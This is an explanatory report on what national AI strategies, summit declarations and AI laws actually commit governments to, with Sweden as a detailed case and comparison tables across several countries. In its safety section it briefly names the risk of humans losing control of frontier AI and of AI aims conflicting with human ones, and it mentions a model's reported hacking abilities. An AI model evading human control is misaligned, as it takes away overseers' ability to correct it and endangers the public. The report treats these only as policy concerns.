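# What national AI strategies and international AI summits commit governments to, and what they leave open

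## What counts as a government commitment on AI

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets out a country's aims and measures for artificial intelligence in areas such as research funding, data centres, schools and tax administration. It usually lacks the force of law. Canada announced the first in 2017, and dozens of governments have since written their own. Since November 2023, governments have also met at international AI summits, where they endorse joint declarations that are politically but not legally binding.

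Many of these texts concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some governments have set up AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. These include the British AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which no longer have "safety" in their names.

| Date | Strategy or summit |
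|---|---|
| March 2017 | Canada funds the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy |
| July 2017 | China issues its New Generation AI Development Plan, with goals up to 2030 |
| March 2018 | France presents its strategy, "AI for Humanity" |
| 2018 | Sweden adopts a "national approach" to AI |
| November 2018 | Germany adopts its AI strategy |
| February 2019 | The US president signs an executive order on American leadership in AI |
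| September 2021 | The United Kingdom publishes its National AI Strategy |
| November 2023 | First AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England |
| May 2024 | Second summit, in Seoul |
| January 2025 | The United Kingdom publishes its AI Opportunities Action Plan |
| February 2025 | Third summit, in Paris |
| July 2025 | The United States publishes America's AI Action Plan; Pakistan's cabinet approves a National AI Policy |
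| February 2026 | Fourth summit, in New Delhi; Sweden adopts its AI Strategy |
| 2026 | Canada publishes a new strategy, "AI for All" |

Some of the plans are now old enough for progress reports. In January 2026, Britain's technology ministry published an update on the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (DSIT, 2026). Others still draw complaints about their basic direction. In *Canada's AI strategy reads like old news*, Wong (2026) objects that Ottawa is pushing adoption before anyone has worked out how to govern the technology.

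### From speech to treaty

Governments can go back on some of these documents much more easily than others. A minister's speech is the easiest to abandon. *Nya näringsministern* (Cavling, 2026) reported that in early December 2026 Sweden's new business minister, Elisabeth Thand Ringqvist, named AI the government's most important issue alongside the climate. Nobody could hold her to that, because she named no action that she or anyone else would take.

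A summit declaration has somewhat more weight because it is written down and other governments can quote it back at a signatory. A national strategy has more weight still, because a cabinet adopts it and the government's agencies have to take notice, but a later cabinet can drop it. Ulf Kristersson, the prime minister who signed Sweden's strategy, lost his majority in the election of 13 September 2026, and parliament re-elected him only on 30 November, according to Cole (2026), in *Sweden set for new right-wing government as left fumbles grip on power*. If his rival had formed the government, she could have shelved the strategy without asking parliament.

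An executive order is an instruction from the head of the executive to the officials below, who must carry it out until a successor cancels it. Donald Trump cancelled Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI in January 2025. Sweden's government does something similar when it gives an agency a formal assignment. It also sends the agencies annual letters that set out how they are to work and spend their money, as the trade body TechSverige explains in *Over a hundred AI gifts before Christmas* (2025).

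Parliament approves a budget line by vote, usually for one year, and funding after that depends on the next budget. A caretaker government submitted Sweden's 2027 budget bill to parliament on 12 November 2026 (Regeringskansliet, *Övergångsregeringen har överlämnat budgetpropositionen för 2027*, 2026), and the ministers who took over had to start on an amending budget within days.

A statute lasts until parliament repeals it, and it can bind private companies as well as officials. Since 1 July 2025, a Swedish act has required owners and operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to publish their energy performance through a common EU database. The EU's AI Act, a regulation that applies directly in every member state, is even harder for Sweden to undo because no single parliament can repeal it.

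Treaties rank highest. A state that ratifies a treaty such as the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI has obligations to the other parties, even after a change of government. Treaties are hard to leave quietly, but their enforcement is often weaker than that of an ordinary statute with fines attached.

### Six questions for any promise

A document's rank is a poor guide to what is in it. A treaty can consist largely of principles, while an annex to a non-binding strategy may oblige an agency to spend a fixed sum by December. So each promise needs its own test:

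1. Who acts? The answer should be a ministry, an agency or a company. A country cannot be called to a meeting to explain itself.
2. What will they do? It should be possible for an outsider to see whether it happened.
3. By when?
4. With what money, and has parliament voted it?
5. How will anyone measure the result?
6. What follows if it is not done?

The answers separate four things that ministers tend to present in the same way: aims, targets, commitments and legal duties. An aim describes something the government would like to see. A target adds a number, and sometimes a date. Pakistan's 2025 policy included targets of one million trained AI professionals and 50,000 AI-driven civic projects, yet seven months after the cabinet approved it, the country's main business daily, Business Recorder, ran an editorial titled *AI policy stuck in limbo* (2026). A commitment states that a named body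 will do a specific thing, which a target need not do, however large its numbers. It is stronger or weaker depending on how many of the remaining questions it answers. A legal duty exists where a statute or treaty obliges someone to act, as with the Swedish data centres, whether or not the current minister is still interested.

### Sweden's strategy put to the test

Sweden is a useful case because its government published a strategy and a detailed action plan together, and the decisions behind several measures are public. The cabinet adopted the strategy on 19 February 2026. That week Deputy Prime Minister Ebba Busch was at the New Delhi summit (Asianet Newsable, 2026).

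*Sweden's AI Strategy* (Government Offices of Sweden, 2026) sets the headline goal of making the country one of the world's top ten AI nations. Under the *Action plan for Sweden's AI Strategy* (Government Offices of Sweden), Vinnova, the state innovation agency, must spend at least SEK 570 million (roughly €50 million) in 2026 within a programme called Advanced Digitalisation. A third promise, the "AI workshop", is more specific than the ranking goal but less specific than the spending requirement. It is a shared set of computing resources, AI services and advice for public bodies.

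| Question | Top-ten ranking | Vinnova's programme | AI workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who? | "Sweden" | Vinnova | The Social Insurance Agency and the Tax Agency |
| What? | Rank among the top ten AI nations | Fund research and innovation, including industrial AI | Build and run shared AI infrastructure |
| By when? | No date | End of 2026 | Limited opening by 1 July 2026, full operation in 2030 |
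| What money? | None attached | At least SEK 570 million | SEK 100 million per agency for 2026, the same estimated for each year to 2030 |
| What measure? | No index chosen | The sum spent | No figure for use or results; a written report by 13 January 2027 |
| If it fails? | Nothing stated | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |

The top-ten aim fails every question except, on a generous reading, the second. The lack of an index matters most. A ranking that gives weight to research papers will produce a different top ten from one that counts data centres or start-ups, so nobody can yet tell whether Sweden is in the top ten or how far outside it is. The government saw this gap, and on the day it adopted the strategy it told two agencies, one for digital government and one for post and telecoms, to propose indicators and report jointly by 28 February each year from 2027 to 2030. The decision, Finansdepartementet's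 *Uppdrag till Myndigheten för digital förvaltning och Post- och telestyrelsen* (2026), allows each agency up to SEK 1.5 million for the work in 2026. That assignment is a proper commitment, with actors, a deadline and money, but it only commits the agencies to measuring Sweden's progress.

Aims can also become more precise when officials summarise them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a database of AI policies. Its entry on *Sweden's AI Strategy* (2026), which an OECD analyst updated in November, lists a top-ten place among the outcomes expected by 2030, but the strategy does not give that date. The entry also lists annual public-sector savings "measured in the billions", but the Swedish government wrote only that earlier estimates showed a potential to save several billion kronor a year. A reader who started from the database would think Sweden had promised a good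 deal more than it has.

Vinnova's entry is far better because it gives an auditor something to check at the end of the year. However, the programme funds work in "nationally prioritised technology areas" as well as industrial AI, and the action plan contains no figure for the AI share. Vinnova could spend the full amount on time without making clear how much went to AI. The spending also wouldn't show whether any factory had come to use AI better.

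The government's decision of 8 January 2026, Finansdepartementet's *Uppdrag till Försäkringskassan och Skatteverket att etablera en AI-verkstad* (2026), required the two agencies to bring an AI workshop "on a limited scale" into use by 1 July, with whatever functions they judged possible under current law and technology. The deadline is firm, but the agencies decide what counts as meeting it. The funding is also only partly committed, since the plan comes to SEK 1 billion over five years, of which parliament had voted the first 200 million. Skatteverket's *Målet för AI-verkstaden* said that a first set of quality-checked AI services would become available during 2026. By 20 July the OECD's entry on the workshop, *AI verkstaden* (2026), described a build-up in stages until 2030 and a pilot in which the municipality of Mörbylånga tested a tool for masking personal data, but did not record that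 the workshop had opened.

None of the three promises has an entry in the last row of the table, which is normal for a strategy. The empty row slightly overstates the agencies' freedom, because Swedish agencies answer to the government and ministers can demand an explanation from them. Apart from elections and embarrassment, nothing comparable holds ministers to their own aims.

### How much of the action plan was new

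The action plan contains 74 measures. Eleven mainly describe something the government "intends to" do. The other 63 describe steps it had already decided on, funded, proposed or, in some cases, finished. The government acknowledges in the introduction that it adopted most of the measures in 2025. Some are older. The mapping and land registration authority delivered its roadmap for digital planning in April 2024, and guidelines on generative AI for public offices were ready in January 2025, thirteen months before the strategy they help carry out.

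The 11 intentions are also the vaguest part of the plan. Only one, a bill on data sharing between public bodies, has a date for action (2026). Two others, a guidance service for data management and new fibre-optic cables, have funding. The remaining eight have neither a date nor funding. They include a cloud policy, an action plan on standards, an invitation to unions and employers to discuss AI at work, and "Team Sweden AI", an initiative to which the government will invite "relevant Swedish stakeholders".

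*Sweden's first comprehensive AI strategy aims for top-10 ranking* (2026), a press release from the Swedish Ministry of Finance, highlights five "new measures". One is support for subsea cables to North America and the Indo-Pacific, but the action plan shows that the government had already allocated SEK 23 million to that work in 2025. Another is a national coordinator for Swedish language models, but the English version of the action plan has no entry for a coordinator.

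The government had announced most of the strategy's substance in the preceding months. The budget for 2026 included money for the AI workshop. *Government's AI investments mark a first step* (2025), from AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, welcomed this in September 2025. The National Archives, Riksarkivet, put the whole package at about SEK 500 million a year from 2026. In December the government used its yearly letters to instruct more than a hundred agencies to report on how they could make more use of AI and data. All of this would have gone ahead without a published strategy.

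Putting 74 measures in one plan lets outsiders see what exists and ask what became of it. The OECD found in *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* that Swedish agencies had previously run their AI projects largely on their own, often without explicit links to any larger strategy. But the plan is weak evidence of new effort, and the organisations closest to it noticed at once. TechSverige (2026), a technology industry group, asked for a more forward-looking action plan and for allocated resources. AI Sweden (2026) wrote that the measures announced so far "will not be enough to get us there". Both have an interest in larger public budgets, but the count of measures supports TechSverige's call for a more forward-looking plan.

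A vague aim in a strategy can later become a firmer commitment. The Swedish government wrote in its February strategy that it would like one of the EU's planned AI gigafactories, very large computing centres for building AI models, to come to Sweden if the financing and energy supply could be arranged. Five months later it assigned the Tax Agency to help make such European centres possible, according to Regeringskansliet's *Sverige och EU tar första steg mot AI-gigafabriker* (2026). On 22 October it empowered the agency to enter a joint procurement agreement with EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, according to Regeringskansliet's *Nästa steg i satsningen på europeiska AI-gigafabriker* (2026). Neither step by itself brings a gigafactory to Sweden, but a named agency now has a task and the legal power to sign, which the strategy did not provide.

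## What national strategies promise on adoption, computing power and investment

Larger governments have promised more than Sweden, but their promises have many of the same gaps. Britain, the EU, the United States, China, India and Brazil all want wider use of AI, more domestic computing power and more investment, but the extent of their commitments varies widely.

The strategies differ partly because they are different kinds of document. The British plan began as an independent report for DSIT, led by Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who chairs a state research agency. Ministers fully agreed to 47 of its 50 recommendations, according to the law firm Wiggin's *AI Opportunities Action Plan is published*. The European Commission, the EU's executive, needs member states to supply much of the money for its *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025). China's cabinet addressed its "AI Plus" guidelines,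 the *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), to every province and ministry. America's AI Action Plan recommends more than 90 actions to federal agencies.

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a spending programme of Rs 103.7 billion (roughly $1.2 billion), in March 2024, according to the prime minister's website, PMIndia. Much of the money pays for access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run most AI models. Brazil presented a four-year spending programme in July 2024.

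| Strategy | Who acts? | What will they do? | By when? | With what money? | What measure? | If it fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Opportunities Action Plan | Technology ministry and others | Expand public computing twentyfold; train 10 million workers | 2030 | £2 billion for computing; up to £500 million to back AI firms | Computing capacity; courses delivered | Nothing stated |
| EU: AI Continent Action Plan | Commission, EuroHPC, member states | Help build up to five gigafactories; at least triple data-centre capacity | No opening date for gigafactories; 2030–2032 for data centres | €20 billion, public and private, for gigafactories | Processors per site; data-centre capacity | Nothing stated |
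| US: AI Action Plan | Federal agencies | More than 90 actions, such as faster permits for data centres | Mostly no date | No total | None for the plan as a whole | Nothing stated |
| China: "AI Plus" | Provinces and ministries, coordinated by the state planning agency | Spread smart devices and AI agents to over 70%, then over 90% | 2027 and 2030 | No figure | "Penetration rate", undefined | Nothing stated |
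| India: IndiaAI Mission | Electronics and IT ministry | Provide 10,000 GPUs; support 13,500 students and 1,050 start-ups | Five years from March 2024; eight for skills | Rs 103.7 billion | Counts of GPUs, students and firms | Nothing stated, but slow spending led to budget cuts |
| Brazil: AI plan for 2024–2028 | Science ministry and partners | Upgrade a national supercomputer; fund AI in business and public services | 2028 | R$23 billion, much of it loans | World ranking for the supercomputer | Nothing stated |

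### Adoption and skills

China's adoption target is the boldest and the least clear. The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The guidelines include no denominator, so the rate could be a percentage of people, companies or machines. They also group agents with AI-equipped phones, cars, robots, household appliances and watches. People replace their phones every few years anyway, so China could get much closer to 90% without any hospital or factory changing how it works.

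Later Chinese documents add numbers. The follow-up plan for manufacturing includes a promise to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises (*Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by CSET). The industry minister called AI in manufacturing a mandatory goal, according to City News Service's *As China Maps the Future, AI Keeps Popping Up Everywhere*. In March 2026 the National People's Congress adopted a five-year plan that China Briefing describes as binding. It aims to raise "core digital economy industries" to 12.5% of GDP (Chu, Chen and Baptista, 2026), up from a target of 10% in the previous plan (Kreab, *Weekly China Insight*, 2026). The new target is easier to check than a penetration rate, but those industries also include telecoms, software and electronics, so China could reach it without much growth in AI.

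Britain's ministers want the fastest AI adoption in the G7, the group of seven large rich democracies. DSIT named no index for measuring this, which is also the weakness of Sweden's top-ten goal. The Commission did give a baseline, reporting that 13.5% of EU companies used AI in 2024. It left measures to raise that share to a separate Apply AI Strategy, which followed in October 2025 with about €1 billion, mostly from existing EU programmes. India focused on government use. Its mission is to set up data units in 50 ministries and departments and carry out 25 applied projects on public-sector problems.

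The skills targets are headcounts, but the British government has reported progress on its target in courses. It raised the target to 10 million workers with key AI skills by 2030, and DSIT then reported that it had worked with companies to deliver more than one million free courses. A clerk who takes three courses adds three to that total. The total also doesn't measure whether anyone can do more at work afterwards.

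India's promise is narrower and costs more per person. The ministry plans to support 8,000 undergraduates, 5,000 master's students and 500 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, and to set up 570 teaching labs. Its target for 2025–26 was only 1,000 full-time students and 120 labs. It has eight years for this part of the mission, but at the 2025–26 rate it would need more than thirteen to support the planned number of students.

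### Computing power

Governments have been most precise about hardware, probably because it is the easiest to count. Britain measures its public AI computing in exaFLOPs, each a quintillion calculations a second. DSIT reported a rise from 2 to 21 exaFLOPs between 2024 and 2025 and a target of 420 for 2030. The promised twentyfold expansion therefore starts from the 2025 level, after the new Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol had opened. Britain added 19 exaFLOPs between 2024 and 2025 and must add another 399 to meet the target.

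The EU already had a network of "AI factories", which combine a supercomputer with data, training and advice for companies and researchers. The Commission counted 13 in April 2025 and now counts 19. The best equipped have up to 25,000 advanced AI processors, and the Commission wants each gigafactory to have more than 100,000, enough to train the next generation of frontier models. It justified the expense by saying that Europe needs such sites to compete globally and to keep its strategic autonomy in science and industry.

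The Commission also promised that all the selected factories would be "fully operational" by the end of 2025. But it planned to buy and install nine new supercomputers for them over 2025 and 2026, so a factory could count as operational while its users were still working on an older machine or one that belonged to someone else.

India set a target of 10,000 GPUs. By December 2025 national capacity had exceeded 38,000, according to *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis* (Menon, 2026), from the Indian research institute PRS. The government bought few of these itself. Private data-centre companies bid to supply them, and the state subsidises their use, so start-ups and researchers pay about Rs 65 an hour. The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, contrasted this with countries where a few corporations control advanced computing and so shape "who gets to innovate".

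China's guidelines call for very large computing clusters, better chips and a national network that sends computing work from the crowded east to the west, where land and power are cheaper. They don't specify a number of chips. The five-year plan adds market mechanisms such as leasing out computing capacity, according to AI News. Brazil's government wants to make its Santos Dumont supercomputer one of the five most powerful in the world. That goal can be checked, but whether Brazil reaches it depends partly on what other countries buy.

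The American administration, by contrast, expects companies to build the data centres, and its plan mainly directs agencies to remove obstacles, for instance by shortening environmental reviews and opening federal land. A government can keep such promises even if no new data centre opens, because a permit does not oblige a company to build.

### New public money and private pledges

The largest sums in these announcements are usually not public money. The main European example is InvestAI, an initiative "to mobilise" €200 billion. When Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced it in Paris, investors and companies had pledged €150 billion of that, and the EU was to contribute the other €50 billion. The initiative includes €20 billion for gigafactories, for which the EU and member states would provide grants and guarantees and private partners would finance the rest.

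Even the public part is mostly not new money. Techzine reported in *EU launches InvestAI* that it would come from existing EU programmes. The amended rules allow the EU to move unused funds to the gigafactories, "provided there are funds available", according to Agence Europe's *EU Council gives go-ahead for first artificial intelligence ‘gigafactories’*. That is a sensible way to use leftover money, but nobody can plan a building costing several billion euros around funds that may not be available.

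Government spending and company pledges are easier to separate in Britain's figures. The £2 billion for computing, up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit (which invests in British AI firms), £187 million for technology skills and just over £100 million for a National Data Library come to about £2.8 billion. DSIT counts £68 billion of investment "pledged" since January 2025, about 24 times as much. A company can usually delay or cancel its pledge when interest rates or chip prices change, and it doesn't have to explain its decision to the government.

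India has a similar gap. Around the New Delhi summit, Reliance Industries pledged $110 billion over seven years and Adani Enterprises $100 billion by 2035, while the government's AI mission has a total budget of roughly $1.2 billion. Brazil's R$23 billion is mainly public, but the largest share goes to business innovation, much of it as loans. China's State Council promised to "intensify" fiscal support but named no sum, and the American plan has no overall budget.

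The private money still matters, because if even half of it arrives, companies will build far more computing capacity than the governments could afford. But under the six questions, only the public money is a government commitment. A minister who adds the two together is taking credit for investment decisions that company boards have not yet made.

### What governments have delivered

Britain has published the fullest account of its own progress. In January 2026 DSIT reported that the government had, by its own assessment, met 38 of the 50 actions in its AI action plan. Alongside the report, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, launched a public dashboard built by the prime minister's data science team, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*.

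The report's assessment is generous, because many of the achievements it lists are first steps. Ministers "designated" five AI Growth Zones, where data centres get help with planning and power, "launched" a health data service and "earmarked" money for cloud computing. The report credits the zones with "generating £28.2 billion in investment" and "creating more than 15,000 jobs", but it also lists moving them "from designation to delivery" as work still to do, so most of that investment and most of those jobs must be forecasts.

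Other results are more convincing. A third of chest X-rays in the National Health Service, or 2.4 million scans, now involve AI. About 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities use Minute, a tool that writes up meetings. Isambard-AI has been running since July 2025. DSIT also set some verifiable near-term deadlines, such as a sixfold increase in supercomputer capacity at Cambridge by spring 2026 and regional trials of an AI planning tool by May.

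Outside commentators were lukewarm about the score. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) called it "a solid C; perhaps even a B minus" and noted that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. The technology trade body techUK argued in *Delivery must now be the focus* that success would depend more on AI spreading through the economy and public services than on how many actions the government had completed "on paper". Its members sell AI, so they gain from wider deployment, but the objection is fair because a count of actions gives a new website the same weight as a new supercomputer.

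India's record has had tougher scrutiny, because a parliamentary committee looked at the money. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, in *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026), set out what the ministry had asked for, received and spent on the mission:

| Financial year | Original budget | Revised budget | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | Rs 5.5 billion | Rs 1.7 billion | Rs 0.19 billion |
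| 2025–26 | Rs 20 billion | Rs 8 billion | Rs 2.6 billion by 31 December 2025 |
| 2026–27 | Rs 10 billion (the ministry asked for 20) | – | – |

By the end of 2025, more than a third of the way through the five-year mission, the ministry had spent less than 3% of the mission's total budget. It told the committee that the early phase had gone into institutions, guidelines and consultations, and that work had recently accelerated. It also said it had already achieved "many" of its targets for 2025–26, but did not list them. The finance ministry cut the 2025–26 allocation because spending was low in the first half of the year. India is thus the only one of the six countries where a delay had a visible consequence, although this fell on the programme and not on anyone responsible for it.

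India's government has reached almost four times its GPU target but spent little of the budget, because private companies bought the chips and the state pays towards the hours that approved users take up. The low spending is therefore probably due partly to low use. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that a minister told parliament in August 2026 that the government had approved 237 projects for subsidised computing, with 9.3 million GPU hours between them. That would keep 38,000 GPUs busy for about ten days. The 20 teams that the government selected to build Indian AI models may have further hours, but the total still looks small for a programme in its third year.

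Officials drew the same conclusion. One told Business Standard in October that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now" (*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026). The government now plans to let suppliers sell capacity to customers worldwide at commercial rates, so that the suppliers stay profitable until Indian demand picks up. It has also changed the terms for the next 10,000 GPUs, and will buy five years of GPU time from the suppliers and distribute it to applicants.

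This second change moves the risk of idle chips from the companies to the taxpayer. The mission began as a way to relieve a shortage of computing power, but the ministry is now guaranteeing sales of surplus capacity. If the government bought every hour on all 10,000 GPUs at Rs 115, the average of the lowest bids in the first three rounds, it would owe about Rs 50 billion over five years, close to half of the mission's budget. Actual prices depend on the chip, and the government may buy fewer hours.

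The mission has done better on models. It aimed to support between 15 and 20, including some with at least 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the government has selected 20 proposals. One company, Sarvam AI, has launched a model with 105 billion parameters. In February 2026 the IT minister announced a second phase with more emphasis on research, according to Bizz Buzz's *AI Mission 2.0 to launch soon; IndiaAI to add 20,000 GPUs* (2026).

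The EU's gigafactories are behind schedule. The European Commission had planned to issue the official call for proposals in the last quarter of 2025, but the EU first had to change the law that governs EuroHPC, and negotiations took longer than expected. The Council of the EU (2025), where national ministers meet, warned that the delay would leave member states less time to use money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund. Ministers adopted the change, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), on 16 January, and the Commission moved the call to the first quarter of 2026.

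Even then, ten governments, including those of France, Germany, Poland and Sweden, attached a statement to the vote. They reaffirmed their "full commitment" to the gigafactories but listed concerns and wanted the necessary conditions in place before the call went out (Council of the EU, 2026). The gigafactories now have a legal basis, which most promises in the table lack, but they are well behind the April 2025 timetable. Sweden's Tax Agency, for example, got the power to join the procurement only in October.

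China's first real deadline comes in 2027. In its annual work report of March 2026, the government pledged to "advance and expand" the initiative, according to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). Without a definition of the penetration rate, officials reporting on it in 2027 will be able to choose a favorable one.

### Running costs and electricity

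A target for computing capacity covers buying machines, but not the power, staff and eventual replacements they need. The Commission acknowledged that each gigafactory would need money for operations as well as construction, but gave no figure for either. One answer in the amended EuroHPC law is for the EU to own a share of the computing time and pass it on to European start-ups, according to *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026), by the digital-policy group Open Future. This arrangement doesn't settle who pays if private customers fail to buy the rest, which India's experience suggests can happen.

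The Indian commentator Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, objects to the mission's emphasis on chips. Computing subsidies take more than 40% of its allocation, according to an analyst Sahdev cites, although computing gets cheaper every year without government help. A GPU is out of date within a few years and nearly worthless after about eight. Sahdev would have India spend the money on data instead, especially data in its many languages, which no foreign company will supply. But a research team that needs chips today gains nothing from lower prices in 2030, and Indian teams have already used the subsidised GPUs to build models. Still, the low uptake in October strengthens the case against buying more GPUs now. Britain will also face the problem of replacing old chips, since Isambard-AI will be five years old at the 2030 deadline.

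Electricity may limit new data centres more than money does. The Commission noted that a data centre in Europe often needs more than 48 months to get its permits, and that developers struggle to find sites with enough power. It wants to triple data centre capacity within five to seven years, so a developer who applied for permits in 2025 could spend most of that time waiting for them. The Commission proposed faster permits for efficient projects through a Cloud and AI Development Act, which the EU had yet to pass. It also promised a separate roadmap in 2026 for the effects on the grid and on other electricity users.

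British ministers have put some Growth Zones near planned small nuclear reactors and offer cheaper energy to zones in Scotland and north-east England. The progress report does not estimate the cost of these discounts. China's government wants to coordinate computing clusters with the power grid. India's parliamentary committee listed "huge power and water consumption by data centres" among its concerns and urged the ministry to consult environmentalists and budget experts, which suggests that members had not seen an adequate plan.

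### Foreign suppliers and displaced workers

Most of these governments give independence as a reason for spending on AI, but most will buy foreign chips to achieve it. The Commission wrote that the EU relies heavily on computing infrastructure "installed in and controlled by other regions of the world", and that this may endanger its economic security. The gigafactories would reduce Europe's use of foreign data centres, but Europe would have to buy up to half a million more processors to equip them. The Commission hopes that this demand will stimulate chip design in Europe and, "in due course", manufacturing. Its main project for European supercomputer chips has a budget of €240 million, compared with €20 billion for the gigafactories.

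India depends on foreign suppliers in the same way. The companies in its scheme offer chips from Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google. In July 2026 the cabinet approved a further semiconductor programme, citing resilient supply chains and national security among its reasons, as reported in Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). The programme is worth Rs 1.27 trillion, about twelve times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission. Yet the 2026 budget also offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they use data centres in India. The ministry defended it as a way to attract global business. The parliamentary committee called the tax holiday a significant issue because India would host the machines and bear the strain on its power and water supplies while collecting less tax.

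Kendall was more modest about what Britain could do, saying of data centres in January 2026, "We shouldn't try to outrun the US or China." Britain's Sovereign AI Unit aims for strength in "critical parts" of the industry, which is achievable with £500 million.

The strategies promise least to people who lose work. The British government set up a Future of Work Unit, with a panel of business and trade-union experts, to study the labour market and advise ministers on when to introduce new policies, but it has not committed to any particular policy if the unit finds large job losses. China's State Council wants officials to use AI to assess risks to employment and to steer "innovation resources" towards fields that create many jobs. It also supports AI training for people looking for new work, but specifies neither a number of places nor a budget. The American plan goes a little further on paper.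 It directs the Labor Department to pay for rapid retraining of workers displaced by AI, but only "where appropriate" and from its existing funds.

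## What strategies and national laws require on safety

Governments' most serious worries about frontier AI are that it could be used to make weapons or carry out large-scale cyberattacks, and that humans could lose control of it. The American, Chinese, EU and British strategies give much less space to these dangers than to data centres. Most binding duties are in separate laws, which in the United States come from individual states.

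### Severe risks in four strategies

America's AI Action Plan has the most specific passages on severe risks, although the administration that wrote it campaigned against AI regulation. Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Federal agencies are to require publicly funded research institutions to use synthetic DNA suppliers that screen their customers. The military research agency DARPA is to launch a programme on understanding and controlling AI systems. The plan sets no deadlines for these tasks, does not require developers to submit their models to CAISI, and gives no agency the power to stop a release.

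The administration followed this with a framework for legislation in March 2026. A later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), lists topics including children, creators, free speech and the workforce, but no severe risks.

China's "AI Plus" guidelines have one paragraph on security, which calls on officials to guard against opaque models, false answers and algorithmic discrimination, and to set up systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The State Council named no ministry to build these systems and mentioned neither weapons nor loss of control. A Chinese standards committee covered both in a safety framework that it revised in September 2025, but the framework is only guidance. China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, mainly concern content and require a security assessment before the launch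 of any public service that could sway opinion.

The British plan recommends that the government "continue to support and grow" the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, and "require" all regulators to publish each year how they have enabled growth and innovation through AI. Regulators have no matching duty to publish which harms they prevented. Britain's 2021 strategy had at least acknowledged the long-term risk of a general AI whose aims conflict with human ones, but it did not oblige any developer to act on that risk. The European Commission left severe risks to the AI Act and used its action plan mainly to promise companies help with compliance.

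### Duties already in law

The EU AI Act is the strictest law in force. Since 2 August 2025, companies that put a new general-purpose model on the EU market have had to document it and publish a summary of its training data. More duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model that took more than 10^25 calculations to train. Developers must notify the Commission of such a model within two weeks. They must also test it, reduce the risks they find, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The preamble lists weapons, offensive hacking and loss of control among these risks.

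The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the act's rules on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring software, until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The proposal left the safety duties on the most powerful models in place.

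| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | None fixed | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Japan's AI promotion law | Fully since September 2025 | None | None |
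| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

South Korea's law requires operators of AI systems trained with at least 10^26 calculations to assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life and report the results to the science ministry. But a company that neglects this duty is fined only if it defies an order to correct the problem, and the ministry promised at least a year without fines. Japan's law is closer to a strategy. It requires companies to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harm and give advice but cannot impose fines.

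California's law applies most fully to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do about the results. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It also protects employees who report dangers. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but the company decides how demanding that framework is.

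New York's act has the same revenue threshold and also requires published frameworks. The state has already opened registration for developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In July 2026, Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits give the state a way to check what companies say about themselves, which published frameworks alone do not provide.

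The EU could fine a developer with €10 billion in turnover up to €300 million, while California could fine it at most $1 million for a single violation. Even for a company just above California's revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The state laws therefore depend more on publicity, whistleblowers and the threat of later lawsuits than on fines.

### Voluntary testing and export controls in the United States

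No federal statute requires American developers to have a frontier model tested before release. But in 2026 the administration began to influence which models the public could use, after Anthropic announced in April that its model Mythos had unprecedented hacking abilities.

Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a "voluntary framework" under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Under one clause, the section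 containing these measures cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

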